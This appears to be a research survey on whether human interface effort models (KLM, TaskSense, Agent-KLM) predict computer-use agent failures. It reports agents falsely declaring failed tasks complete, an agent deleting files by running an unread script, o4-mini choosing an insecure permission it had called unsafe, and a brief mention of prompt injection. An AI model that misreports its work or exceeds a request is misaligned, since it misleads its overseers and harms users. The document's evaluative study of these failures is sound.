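*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested whether segments of work fail independently by giving them to agents one at a time and then joining the same segments into chains. The agents called software functions instead of using a screen. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single segments. If failures were independent, it would have passed about 35% of 20-segment chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not recheck every intermediate result in a chain. *APIFlow-Bench* attributes the rest to genuine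 competence.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding a useful null model but not a confirmed law. According to the survey, the evidence points to runs that either go well or go badly wrong, for reasons researchers can't yet predict.

### Success by human step count

*MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorted 201 desktop tasks by the number of on-screen steps a person took. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared 136 simple interactions with 90 complex business workflows. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated the fewest actions an expert would need for tasks within one application, tasks across several, and tasks across several that also involve conditions.

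The table's last column shows the p^n predictions for the longer groups, with p calculated from the shortest group. Yan and colleagues don't report the average number of steps in each group, so the calculation uses assumed averages of 3, 7.5 and 15 steps.

| Benchmark and agent | Human steps | Success, % | Predicted, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPWorld, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0–5 | 90.4 | Used to set p |
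| | 5–10 | 72.3 | 78 |
| | 10 or more | 35.6 | 60 |
| UI-CUBE, UiPath agent with GPT-5 | 5.6 | 84.8 | Used to set p |
| | 41.4 | 19.4 | 30 |
| UI-CUBE, Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 5.6 | 66.7 | Used to set p |
| | 41.4 | 9.5 | 5 |
| WindowsWorld, Gemini 3 Flash | 9.7 | 35.9 | Used to set p |
| | 18.1 | 17.5 | 15 |
| | 27.8 | 14.0 | 5 |

These agents all perform well below today's best, so the table is useful for seeing how success rates change with task length, but not for judging how high they are now. The formula gets the general direction right and some of the numbers nearly right, which is good for a model with only one constant.

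The prediction is furthest off on MCPWorld's longest tasks, and the time limit could explain why. Yan and colleagues stopped every attempt after 300 seconds. Their percentages correspond to 59 failed tasks, of which 11 ran out of time. If all 11 were among the 45 longest tasks, and the agent would have completed them with more time, its success rate on that group would have been 60%, the same as predicted. These assumptions are the most generous possible to the time-limit explanation, but they mean the steep drop is not good evidence that long tasks become harder at each step.

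Yan and colleagues also ran the agent with application tools in place of the screen. Its success rate fell only from 63% on the shortest tasks to 40% on the longest, so the number of clicks a human would need is a weaker predictor for an agent that doesn't click. The tool agent did worse than the screen agent on short tasks, largely because many functions had no tool, and slightly better on long ones.

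Cristescu and colleagues interpret their results as a "capability cliff". The agents they tested achieved 68% to 87% of the human success rate on simple tasks but only 15% to 32% on complex ones, and the researchers argue that a difference in scale alone would have kept this ratio steady. Under p^n, however, the ratio should shrink as tasks get longer, because the agents' larger error rate compounds faster. The formula predicts success rates between 5% and 30% for the five agents on the complex tasks. Their actual rates were between 9.5% and 19.4%, and four of the five did better than predicted. Steady compounding would therefore produce a drop about as large as the one observed.

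The formula badly overestimates human performance on the complex tasks. People completed 97.9% of the simple tasks, which predicts 85% on the complex ones, but they completed only 61.2%. They were new to the software, and some tasks required answers in JSON, a data format in which one misplaced comma can spoil the result. Length doesn't explain much of the variation among the complex tasks either. People completed 50% of the expense-report tasks, which averaged 34 steps, and 50% of the business-process tasks, which averaged 75.

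*OS-Marathon* (2026) tested people and agents on long, repetitive tasks. People completed 82.6% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 11.5%, and every other agent completed less than 3%. To succeed, an agent had to plan the work, repeat the same procedure consistently and carry out closing actions that the instructions only implied.

### Equal length, unequal difficulty

Li and colleagues checked whether tasks that span several applications are harder only because they are longer. They selected single-application and multi-application tasks with almost the same minimum length, averaging 10.92 and 11.26 steps respectively. The success rate was 46.2% on the single-application tasks and 14.3% on the multi-application tasks.

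In the table's WindowsWorld rows, the formula fits the two shorter groups well, but the longer group also has more switching between applications, and this comparison suggests that switching causes many of the failures. Fitting p to those groups would give a reasonable curve, but it would attribute the effect of switching to task length and so mispredict long tasks within a single application. The percentages suggest that the single-application group had only 13 or 26 tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The failures may also come from something that accompanies switching, such as carrying information from a spreadsheet into an email.

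In UI-CUBE, Cristescu and colleagues ran each task at three screen resolutions. Claude Computer Use 4.0 completed 89.0% of the simple tasks at 1,024 × 768 pixels and 37.5% at 4K, the highest resolution. A person would need essentially the same clicks at each resolution, so a step count would have predicted no difference.

### Which steps to count

The steps in p^n are hard to count because a step can be defined in more than one way. For *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) wrote out an efficient human route for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks, performed each route to check it, and counted the steps in two ways. One count treats every action as a step. The other combines into one step the actions that a person could perform after a single look at the screen, such as clicking a cell, typing a formula and filling the column.

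How actions are counted changes which tasks look longest. Spreadsheet tasks average 13.6 single actions, more than tasks in any other application. When Abhyankar and colleagues grouped the actions, the spreadsheet average fell to 5.9, while the email average fell only from 9.6 to 8.8 and became the highest. The grouped count seems closer to the number of separate decisions an agent makes, and it is probably the better n for an agent that receives one screenshot at a time. The KLM similarly omits mental operators within a practised sequence.

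Abhyankar and colleagues compared these routes with the published runs of 16 agents and found that the leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. They don't report whether success fell as the human step count rose. Because OSWorld is widely used, researchers could use their human step counts to test this for many newer agents too.

A score fixed in advance can't use the number of steps an agent takes, and that number is partly a result of failure, because an agent that gets stuck keeps clicking until it runs out of steps. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) reports that failed runs averaged 2.8 times as many steps as successful ones for one small model and 2.5 times for another.

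Step limits create another link between length and failure. In WindowsWorld, agents could take 15 steps on single-application tasks and up to 40 on the most complex ones. These limits were only about 1.4 to 1.6 times the expert minimum. An agent as inefficient as those in OSWorld-Human would often hit the limit unless it combined several actions in one step.

*Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, shows how much a step limit can affect success rates. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of the tasks perfectly within 100 steps and 76.5% within 200. Its success rate was still rising at 200 steps, and 14.5% of the runs reached that limit. In one of them, the agent had to plan a birthday weekend in New York. It spent 140 steps comparing hotel prices and filtering baseball games, but never opened the individual game pages to record prices and never wrote the summary. More steps might have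 helped, but so would better judgment about what to skip.

### Failures cluster at particular stages

The p^n formula applies when every step is equally likely to succeed. In real tasks, one hard step can lower the success rate more than all the others together. If nine steps each have a 99% chance of success and a tenth has a 10% chance, the whole task succeeds about 9% of the time. Adding ten more 99% steps lowers that only to about 8%.

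Park, Shim and Gong (2026), in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, found this kind of pattern on phones. They filled ten simulated apps with content for ten invented users, so the same request led through different screens. Six open models attempted 1,200 tasks and completed about half. Park and colleagues divided the routes into 67 subgoals, such as opening a list or finding a particular item, and measured how often agents failed at each one after reaching it.

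The failures were concentrated at a few subgoals. One task required the agent to open a list of followed accounts, switch to the video tab, open a particular video and like it. Every attempt that reached the third subgoal failed there. Another task was among the shortest in the set by number of subgoals. It had only one, opening a scheduled meeting from the home screen, and agents failed it 90% of the time.

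Agents succeeded about 12 percentage points less often on average at stages where the screen showed a user's own content than at stages with shared controls. They often picked an item similar to the intended one, sometimes before they had scrolled far enough to see the right one. This fits the finding that similar items cause many of the wrong choices in text lists. The models were small, with 7 to 30 billion parameters, so a leading agent might pass many of these stages, though it would probably still have weak points, perhaps in other places.

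The WindowsWorld results also conflict with the assumption that every step is equally risky. Li and colleagues recorded the first checkpoint that each agent missed in multi-application tasks. For Gemini 3 Flash working from screenshots, 23% of runs failed at the first checkpoint. Of the runs that passed it, 34% failed at the second, and of those that passed both, 42% failed at the third. If steps were independent and equally risky, these percentages would be roughly the same.

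If a few stages cause most failures, an analyst should look for those stages instead of adding up the steps. Longer tasks have more places where such a stage could occur, which is one reason length still predicts failure on average. But a length score can't distinguish the meeting task, which agents nearly always failed, from other tasks with one subgoal.

### The same task, run again

An agent that completes a task once may fail it on the next attempt, even though the task is the same length. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran agents three times on each OSWorld task. The table compares how often an agent succeeded on all three runs of a task with how often it would have if every task had the same chance of success.

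| Agent | Average success, % | Succeeded all three times, % | Expected with equal tasks, % | Average success with clearer instructions, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with Agent S3 | 57.6 | 45.4 | 19 | 68.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 35 | 73.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8 | 35.7 | 13 | 55.5 |

The gap between the third and fourth columns shows that agents succeed repeatedly on some tasks and fail repeatedly on others, so a difficulty scale has stable differences to predict. If success rates follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve often used for rates), these figures imply that a perfect predictor could explain 60% to 72% of the variance in single runs and 80% to 90% in three-run averages.

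The last column shows that some of those stable differences have nothing to do with length. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to specify what the grading program would check, but not how to do the task, GPT-5's success rate rose by more than ten points. A KLM analyst would have given both versions the same score because the on-screen method is the same.

They also tried removing chance from the agents' choices, so that the same input would always produce the same output. This made two small models more reliable and one less so. Cosmetic changes to the screen made Claude less reliable. Much of the variation between runs therefore seems to come from small differences in what the agent sees or how it plans, which a fixed description of the task can't include.

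### Agent-KLM

*Beyond Task Completion* (Hu et al., October 2026) is the study closest to the question of whether human effort predicts agent failure. It compares people and agents on the same tasks and separates success from interaction cost.

The tasks use terminal programs, which show menus, lists and panels in a text window and are controlled from the keyboard. The KLM operators for pointing and moving a hand to the mouse therefore don't apply. Hu and colleagues wrote 84 tasks for 15 programs that first appeared in 2026, so that models were unlikely to have seen the programs in training. A separate program checked whether each attempt produced the right result.

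Six experienced terminal users attempted every task, in shuffled order and with the mouse disabled. The agents saw the same screens, started each task with no memory of earlier ones, and had up to 100 turns. The five agent configurations were DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash, each tested with plain text and with colour-labelled text, and an experimental version of Flash that worked from images. Each configuration attempted every task three times.

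Agent-KLM, their adaptation of the model, defines two costs for an agent:

interpretation cost = total reasoning tokens over all turns

operation cost = total key presses over all turns

A capital letter counts as two key presses because it needs Shift, so typing "Abc" takes four. The two measures have different units, so Hu and colleagues report them separately, whereas the KLM adds up times in seconds. For people, the matching measures are the time from the first screen to submission and the number of keys pressed.

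People succeeded on 76.4% of their first attempts, and V4 Pro with plain text succeeded on 82.9%. The next table compares the two across the 84 tasks using rank correlations, which measure how similarly two lists order the tasks.

| Measures compared | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates of people and agent | 0.35 | −0.03 to 0.57 |
| Human time and agent reasoning tokens | 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.75 |
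| Key presses, all keys | 0.77 | 0.46 to 0.88 |
| Key presses, letters, digits and symbols only | 0.89 | 0.65 to 0.94 |
| Key presses, all other keys | 0.48 | 0.06 to 0.71 |

In all five configurations, the agent reasoned more on tasks that took people longer and used more key presses on tasks that took people more key presses. Both correlations were significant. Human failures predicted agent failures much less well, and the correlation between human and agent success was not significant in any configuration. Five tasks had high success for the agent and low success for people, and six had the reverse.

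Hu and colleagues conclude that effort, measured in time and tokens, corresponds between people and agents but success does not. Their intervals support a weaker conclusion, because the interval for the success correlation runs from slightly below zero to 0.57 and the one for effort starts at 0.20, so the two overlap over most of their length. The true correlation for success could be moderate, and they do not report a test of whether it differs from the others.

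### Why costs can agree when failures do not

Some of the agreement on effort arises because the task itself determines how much typing is needed. If a task requires a long sentence, everyone has to type it, which is why letters, digits and symbols have the highest correlation. But the agent can send the whole sentence as one action, so forty more key presses may add almost nothing to its risk of failure.

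For the other keys, such as arrows and Delete, the correlation is 0.48. Arrow and other navigation keys made up 42% of people's key presses but 14% of the agent's, and people deleted much more often. People and agents can find the same tasks more laborious even if they do them differently and run into different problems.

Effort also adds up over the whole attempt, so one slip barely changes the total, but success can depend on a single detail such as saving the file.

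In Hu and colleagues' examples, the agent's workload changes while its success rate stays the same. In one task, the agent had to add a line to a card in two versions of the same program. One version confirmed the change and named the file it had saved, while the other only showed the new text. The agent succeeded every time in both, but without the confirmation it used 61,400 reasoning tokens instead of 1,500 and pressed 46 keys instead of 14. A less persistent agent, or one with a tight step limit, might have failed without the confirmation.

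### How much of the mismatch is noise?

Three attempts per task allow only four success rates: 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. Many tasks must have tied at 100%, which leaves fewer differences in rank to compare. Costs vary continuously, so they would show a stronger correlation even if the underlying success rates were just as closely related.

However, the agent results are not mostly noise. Hu and colleagues measured agreement among the five configurations using Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. W was 0.76 for success, 0.86 for interpretation cost and 0.89 for operation cost. With five rankings, a W of 0.76 is equivalent to an average correlation of 0.70 between pairs of configurations. The configurations could not have agreed so well if three attempts were too few to reveal which tasks are hard for an agent.

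This also gives a rough limit on how much noise could have weakened the correlation between the agent's success rates and people's. If the agent's rates are reliable enough to correlate at 0.70 with one another, noise in them could have reduced a true correlation of about 0.42 to the observed 0.35. The human rates are noisy too, because they come from one attempt each by six people. If they are about as reliable as the agent's, the true correlation would be about 0.50. The true relation between human and agent failures may therefore be moderate, but it is probably not as strong as the relation between key presses.

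All five configurations use DeepSeek models, and four of them are the same two models with slightly different text. Their agreement may partly reflect shared training. The study shows that the same tasks are hard for these agents, but Claude or GPT models might well struggle with different ones.

### The missing test

Hu and colleagues correlate human effort with agent effort and human success with agent success, but they don't correlate human effort with agent failure. A difficulty scale based on human effort needs that last comparison, which would show whether agents fail more often on tasks that take people more time or more key presses.

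The published figures can't settle this, because two measures that each correlate with a third need not correlate with each other. Human and agent key presses have a correlation of 0.77. Suppose the agent also failed more often on tasks where it pressed more keys, with a correlation of −0.5 between its key presses and its success rate. The correlation between human key presses and agent success could then be anywhere from −0.94 to +0.17, so even its direction would be uncertain.

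Hu and colleagues have released anonymised records of all the runs, which should be enough to answer the question. With 84 tasks, a correlation has to reach about 0.21 to be distinguishable from chance, and somewhat more in practice, because the tasks come from only 15 programs and those within a program are probably alike. The analysis should count the text that a task requires separately from other key presses, since long text takes people effort to type without necessarily making the agent more likely to fail.

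It would still not fully test the KLM, because Hu and colleagues measured people's effort instead of predicting it from a written method. Their participants were also new to the programs, so their times include exploring and correcting mistakes, which the KLM leaves out. The measured times may predict agent failure better than a KLM total does, because an agent that starts each task with no memory is also new to the program. An analyst could check this by writing a KLM method for each of the 84 tasks and comparing the KLM totals and the measured times with the agents' failures.

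## Does mental load on people predict agent errors?

Mental load on people predicts some agent errors but not others. A 2025 study compared the two step by step and found that agents failed more often on steps where people had more to plan, choose between or read. But agents rarely failed at arithmetic, which is slow for people, and often failed to check their own results, which people do quickly.

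### One operator for all thinking

The KLM adds 1.35 seconds whenever a user stops to think, whatever the thought is about. For example, *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) estimates the effort of using engineering software and adds 1.35 seconds before a typed value, a choice or a line of code. Looking for a familiar button and working out which of forty expense claims don't match their receipts would each add 1.35 seconds, though the second could take several minutes.

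Kieras leaves out such problem-solving, but a forecast of agent failures has to include it. Hu and colleagues use reasoning tokens as the agent's counterpart of mental time. The token count measures how much an agent thinks, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of thinking.

### Eight kinds of mental step

In *TaskSense*, Yin, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the single M with eight types of mental step. They drew the types from earlier theories of cognition and from a study in which five people thought aloud while planning trips, doing research and making slides. They call the series of mental steps before an action a cognitive chain. Some actions have no mental steps before them. For example, someone who has decided to select three files doesn't have to decide again before the second and third clicks.

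Each mental step has a difficulty index, which depends on the situation, and a weight, which depends only on the type of step. Yin, Hu and colleagues fitted the weights to the times people took. Deciding has two weights, one for choosing among options listed on the screen and one for open-ended decisions.

| Mental step | Difficulty index | Weight, seconds per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Orient: plan the next subgoal | log(steps completed) + log(steps to come) | 0.005 |
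| Find: locate a control | log(n + 1) for n candidates | 0.563 |
| Extract: get a fact from text or an image | log(m + 1) for m pieces of information | 1.416 |
| Recall: remember something seen earlier | 1 − e^(−d/t), where d is the number of steps since then | 0.447 |
| Decide between listed options | Rises with the logarithm of the number of options | 0.742 |
| Decide without listed options | Rises with the range of possibilities | 1.506 |
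| Compute: do mental arithmetic | Rises with the complexity of the calculation | 5.120 |
| Create: write something new | Rises with the number of points in the content | 1.422 |
| Verify: check a result | Rises with the amount to check | 0.778 |

The index for deciding between listed options follows Hick's law, and the one for recalling follows a forgetting curve, in which t sets how fast the memory fades. The model adds the mental steps together:

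T = 0.859 + Σ (K × I)

T is the pause in seconds between the end of one action and the start of the next, K is the weight, and I is the difficulty index. The constant 0.859 is the pause when there are no mental steps, which Yin, Hu and colleagues interpret as the time needed to prepare the movement. The estimate for a whole task is the sum over its steps.

They don't state the base of the logarithms, but it is almost certainly 2. They write that the index for finding a control falls to 1 when the user already knows where it is. In that case n is 1, so the formula gives log(1 + 1), which equals 1 only in base 2.

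Suppose a user has to find one control among 15 and then decide between 3 options. The index for finding is log₂ 16 = 4, and the index for deciding, using Hick's log₂(n + 1), is log₂ 4 = 2. The pause is 0.859 + 4 × 0.563 + 2 × 0.742 = 4.6 seconds. With natural logarithms, the pause would be 3.4 seconds. A KLM analyst would allow 1.35 seconds for the same thinking with one M operator, or 2.7 seconds with two.

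The weights are hard to compare across types because the indices have different units. Computing has by far the largest weight, but Yin, Hu and colleagues used an AI model to label the steps and told it to rate a calculation's complexity from 0 to 1, with about 0.1 for comparing two numbers. If that rating is the index, comparing two numbers takes half a second, and even the hardest calculation takes less time than extracting one fact from 15 pieces of information, which takes 5.7 seconds.

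The weight for orienting is so small that planning has almost no effect on the estimate. With 20 steps completed and 8 to come, orienting adds 0.03 seconds. This may be because the participants had memorised the method for each task and practised it, which left them little to plan. (As printed, the formula also has no value at the start of a task, when the number of completed steps is zero.)

### Predicting how long people take

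Yin, Hu and colleagues tested the model on 18 office and web tasks, such as deleting only the temporary files in a folder, highlighting the weekends in a column of dates, and copying interview times from four emails into a calendar. Six people from a university campus each did every task, which gave 108 recordings and 2,360 steps. GPT-4o described each action, and Gemini 2.5 Pro inferred the mental steps that preceded it and estimated their difficulty. Four researchers then corrected these labels without seeing how long the steps had taken.

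The next table compares how much variance (R²) the full model and two simpler ones explain. The last column shows the typical error, as a fraction of the average task time, when the researchers fitted the model to five people and predicted the sixth.

| Model | R² for steps, automatic labels | R² for steps, corrected labels | R² for tasks, corrected labels | Error for a new person, corrected labels |
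|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same time for every step | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 58.2% |
| Types of mental step only | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 42.8% |
| Types and difficulty indices | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 37.4% |

(One sentence in the paper swaps the 0.28 and the 0.46, but its abstract and results table agree with the figures here.)

The full model explains nearly half the variance between steps, which is good given how much people's pauses vary. Most of the improvement comes from knowing the type of mental step. The logarithms and other index formulas add 0.10 to R² with hand-corrected labels. With automatic labels, they add only 0.03 and reduce the error for a new person only from 46.7% to 46.1%. That is discouraging for scoring hundreds of benchmark tasks, because correcting the labels by hand takes a lot of work.

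The researchers also tested the model only on new people, not on new tasks, and compared it with a constant time per step rather than a KLM estimate with carefully placed Ms. The model probably predicts pauses better than the KLM does, but the researchers didn't measure by how much.

The weight for verifying is less certain than the others. The labelling model was instructed to add a Verify step to the last action of each subtask. The formula uses an action's mental steps to explain the pause before that action, but a person can only check the result afterwards. Unless the researchers moved these steps when they corrected the labels, they fitted the weight for verifying to the wrong pauses. The rule also marks where a check would make sense, whether or not the person made one.

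### Where agents had trouble

The researchers then ran four agent set-ups on the same 18 tasks. They used the human recordings to work out the essential steps and the thinking each one required. They judged by hand whether the agent succeeded at each step and, if not, which kind of thinking had gone wrong.

Agents succeeded less often at orienting, deciding and extracting as the estimated difficulty for people rose. That difficulty only weakly predicted their success at finding, computing and verifying. Agents often failed to find the right control, rarely failed at a calculation, and did consistently poorly at verifying. In one task, an agent used a spreadsheet lookup formula to copy salaries from one table to another and didn't notice that the result was an "N/A" error.

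Human thinking time can misrank how difficult tasks are for agents. Each unit of computing adds 5.1 seconds to the estimate, while each unit of verifying adds 0.8 seconds. A task with a hard calculation would therefore score as more difficult than one with a result to check, but the agents in this test were more likely to fail the task with the check. The KLM would give both tasks the same score, so it would miss the difference between them.

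On the human-limits view, arithmetic should be easy for agents, so the result for computing supports that view. The results for deciding and extracting fit the task view better, since more options or more text seem to make these steps harder for both people and agents. But agents made some poor decisions for a reason that had little to do with mental load. They didn't know what the user would like when they had to choose a well-located hotel or write a review.

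Every orienting step has the same weight, so orienting steps differ in difficulty only by the number of steps completed and still to come. Oddly, those numbers hardly affected how long people paused, but they correlated with agent failures. The index may measure how far the agent is into a task, and so how many chances it has had to lose track, rather than how much a person has to think.

The scoring rules could also have produced some of this trend. The researchers left out steps that an agent never reached because of an earlier failure, and steps that failed because of an earlier error. The later steps they scored therefore came mainly from attempts that had gone well, which makes agents look better late in a task. But if an agent ended the task itself, the steps it skipped counted as failures, which makes agents look worse late in a task, where the orienting index is highest.

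The step-by-step test used 18 tasks and agents from 2025, so the exact pattern may not hold for other work or newer models. Nobody appears to have repeated it with 2026 agents. Later studies use other tasks and sort failures differently, but several can show whether agents still fail to check their work.

### Is checking still a weak point?

An agent that skips a check fails only if there was an error to catch. If e is the chance that an attempt contains an error and c is the chance that the agent finds and fixes it, then

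failure rate = e × (1 − c)

If an agent makes an error in 30% of attempts (e) and catches and corrects 20% of those errors (c), it fails 24% of the time. Either raising c to 80% or lowering e to 7.5% reduces the failure rate to 6%. The same failed attempt can therefore count as a planning or aiming error if the researcher asks what went wrong first, or as a failure to check if the researcher asks what could have saved the attempt.

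*Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) tested a system that divides a task among several screen agents. The system reported success in 111 of 125 failed tasks (89%), close to the 87% of imperfect attempts that agents reported as complete on the Artificial Analysis office tasks. The paper traced 53% of the 111 false reports to a single agent's mistakes in operating the screen, and another 30% to dividing up the task or combining the results. Better checking might have caught many of these errors, but it wouldn't have prevented them.

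In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 failed attempts from public runs on five benchmarks and judged 122 to be genuine failures. Most of the others were correct answers that the grading program had rejected or tasks that were impossible to complete. The researchers assigned each failure to the earliest error that decided the outcome. They attributed 39.3% of the genuine failures to verification and feedback, more than to planning or to carrying out the actions.

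In 36 of those 48 cases, the agent repeated an action without noticing that it had no effect. In one, it clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". Only 12 attempts, or 10% of the genuine failures, involved stopping too early or missing a check. The exact shares are uncertain because the two AI models that first labelled the failures agreed only moderately on the causes (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

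Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, used a different scheme that allowed several labels per failure. Their cognitive failures include misunderstanding the goal, choosing the wrong next step, wrongly assuming an action worked, and stopping too early. Zhou and colleagues recognised failures to self-check in a sample of 80 failed GPT-5.4 attempts, but they charted each one under the navigation or workflow problem that came with it.

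| Study | Seeing and aiming | Planning and workflow | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, five benchmarks | 13.9%, including other execution errors | 35.2% | 39.3%, mostly repeated actions with no effect |
| Choi and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini on OSWorld | 73.1% misread the screen, 27.5% missed the target | 82.6% | Counted under planning |
| Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.4 on desktop tasks | 38.7% could not find or reach the control | 61.3% | Counted under the other two |

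Depending on the study, checking is either the largest error category or not a category at all, mainly because the studies define it differently. The table therefore can't show whether agents have improved at checking since 2025. Without common definitions, it also can't supply error rates for a refitted model.

The study by Choi and colleagues helps explain why difficulty for people poorly predicted whether agents could find a control. In 67.1% of the OSWorld cases, the agent missed an operation that was hidden until it opened a menu or used a shortcut. The TaskSense index counts the candidates a person has to look through, so it gives a nearly empty screen a low score even if the right command is hidden. The problem was much rarer on a web benchmark (8.0%), where pages usually show their controls directly. The most common failure there was a click that missed its target (70.0%).

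### Less to plan, but no fewer failures

Planning errors are common in these studies, but giving an agent a plan barely changed its success rate in one test. Zhou and colleagues took 176 tasks and added step-by-step directions to the instructions, such as which menu to open and when to press Ctrl+S. GPT-5.4's success rate went from 59.7% to 60.2%, while its average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds.

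The directions reduced the work of finding a method without making the agent noticeably more reliable. Hu and colleagues found the same gap between effort and failure in terminal programs. A model of planning load could accurately predict how much an agent has to work out and still mispredict whether it will succeed.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had more success with instructions that described the finished result instead of the method. An agent can check its work against such a description, which could explain the difference. But the two studies used different tasks and agents, and the clearer instructions may also have corrected misunderstandings from the start.

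Agents have more errors to catch in longer tasks, but they spend little effort catching them. *OSWorld 2.0* divided agents' work into five-step stretches and classified the main activity in each. Verification accounted for 9.8%, and no model spent more than 7% of its effort on recovery and repair combined. In an expense-claim task, an agent read the rules, compared the bank charges and submitted the report, but the form could still contain wrong or missing details.

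In the same study, 11.1% of the tasks that take a skilled person less than 30 minutes were easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard. Judging from the percentages, there were probably only nine such tasks. Some required the agent to look at an edited image or video and judge whether it was right, which a person can do at a glance.

As agents improve, a larger share of their failures may come from stopping too soon. In *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional engineering work, the two strongest models failed mainly by declaring the work complete too early, while weaker models more often ran out of turns. The stronger models finish more of the work, so they have more opportunities to submit something with an error in it, and the result doesn't mean they are worse at checking.

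The problem also persists in newer models. Shen and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and list unsaved or uncommitted results among the most frequent kinds of error. In a travel-booking task, an agent made the right number of confirmed bookings, five, but one was a duplicate and another trip was missing. Shen and colleagues don't report how much each kind of error contributed, so we can't tell from these examples whether the newest models check more reliably than those from 2025.

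### People and agents on altered websites

Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) make the most direct recent comparison in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*. They ran each of 519 web tasks twice, once on a normal website and once on a version with a fault that a competent user could detect and work around. The instructions and required result stayed the same. In one kind of fault, the page reports that it has saved a change when nothing has reached the server, so the agent has to check again to discover that the save failed.

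They labelled each fault with the main ability needed to recover from it. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate fell for each ability. The agent figures are averages over six agents, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which all read a text version of the page. The human figures are for first attempts at a subset of 140 tasks.

| Ability needed to recover | Fall for agents, points | Fall for people, points |
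|---|---|---|
| Backtracking from a blocked path | 33.3 | 9.1 |
| Verification | 32.6 | 10.0 |
| Grounding | 25.6 | 13.3 |
| Planning | 17.4 | 7.1 |
| State tracking | 14.3 | 18.2 |
| Patience with slow or unreliable responses | 10.0 | Rose by 28.6 |
| Exploration when the usual control is missing | 7.2 | 10.0 |

Checking was still a clear weakness for these agents. The faults that required it lowered their scores by about three times as many points as they lowered people's. Missed checks also caused some of the backtracking failures. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to return an item to an online shop, saw a false success message, and finished without checking the order's status. It completed the same task on the normal website.

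People and agents didn't find the same faults hardest. People lost the most points on state tracking, which affected agents less than most other faults. But the human groups are small. The fall for verification is a net loss of two tasks out of about 20, and the odd result for patience comes from about seven tasks. The small fall for agents on exploration may also be misleading, because these tasks were already hard for them on the normal websites.

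How an agent sees the page affects how it fails. For the six text-based agents, 75% of the classified failures ended with the agent declaring the task finished although a required change was missing, and 7% ended with the agent stuck, for example repeating an action. For three agents that saw only screenshots, 42% ended with the agent wrongly declaring the task finished and 57% ended with it stuck. Screenshot agents often had trouble operating the page, so better checking would help them less until they could operate it. Even so, verification faults caused the largest fall in success for all three.

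An agent that declares a task finished too early may have misunderstood what the task required rather than failed to check. The websites were also designed to go wrong, so the failure rates are higher than in ordinary use. But the paired runs are better evidence about checking than a count of failure labels, because the fault is the only planned difference between the two runs in each pair.

The faults mainly made the tasks more work for people. On first attempts, the median number of clicks, key presses and other browser events rose from 37 to 47, and the median time rose from 75.7 to 82.0 seconds. On a difficulty scale based on human time, the altered tasks would therefore be about 8% harder, but the same kinds of fault lowered the six agents' success rates by an average of 22.9 percentage points.

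## Do these models predict unsafe actions?

Human interface models can help predict one kind of unsafe action, where the agent accidentally presses the wrong button. They are much less useful for predicting harm that comes from a bad decision, and they have no term for how much damage an action does. No published study appears to have compared KLM totals, indices of difficulty or menu sizes with rates of unsafe actions, so the evidence is indirect.

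An agent can also do harm while completing a task. For example, a user might ask an agent to clear their YouTube history, and the agent might clear the whole browsing history. This would count towards the success rate if the test checked only that the YouTube entries were gone.

### Three routes to harm

In a slip, the agent intends the right action but carries out a different one. *RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports slips with pop-ups. Agents usually tried to close a pop-up by clicking its X, but often missed and clicked the pop-up itself.

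When an agent has a mistaken plan, it carries out the plan correctly, but the plan itself is wrong. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested nine models on 90 desktop tasks designed to provoke such plans. In one task, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents often chose one by its name without reading it, which deleted all the files. In another, the user asks the agent to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them. o4-mini wrote that permission code 777 was insecure and 700 was safer, then typed the command with 777. The two commands take the same number of keystrokes, so their KLM totals are identical.

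The third route is a harmful instruction, either from the user or from text that an attacker has planted in a web page or email (prompt injection). Sending a fraudulent email takes the same clicks as sending an honest one.

Interface difficulty should predict slips best, because small targets and similar labels make slips more likely. It should barely predict whether an agent agrees to a harmful request, though it may predict whether the agent can carry it out. It should partly predict mistaken plans, because an agent that meets an obstacle may look for a forceful way around it, but the number of clicks a task takes doesn't indicate whether the request is foolish.

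An agent can click a pop-up deliberately or by missing the X, and Yang and colleagues' tests counted both as unsafe. A separate AI judge checked the agents' reasoning for signs of risky intent. Averaged over ten models, agents showed such intent in 90.3% of the pop-up tasks and triggered the risk in 57.2%. Llama-3.2-90B triggered the risk more often (72.0%) than it showed intent (66.3%), so some of its clicks were probably accidents, unless the judge missed the intent. Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the unsafe clicks were misses.

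### What a slip costs

The risk from slips depends on how likely an error is at each step and on what the error does:

risk from slips = Σ (pᵢ × hᵢ)

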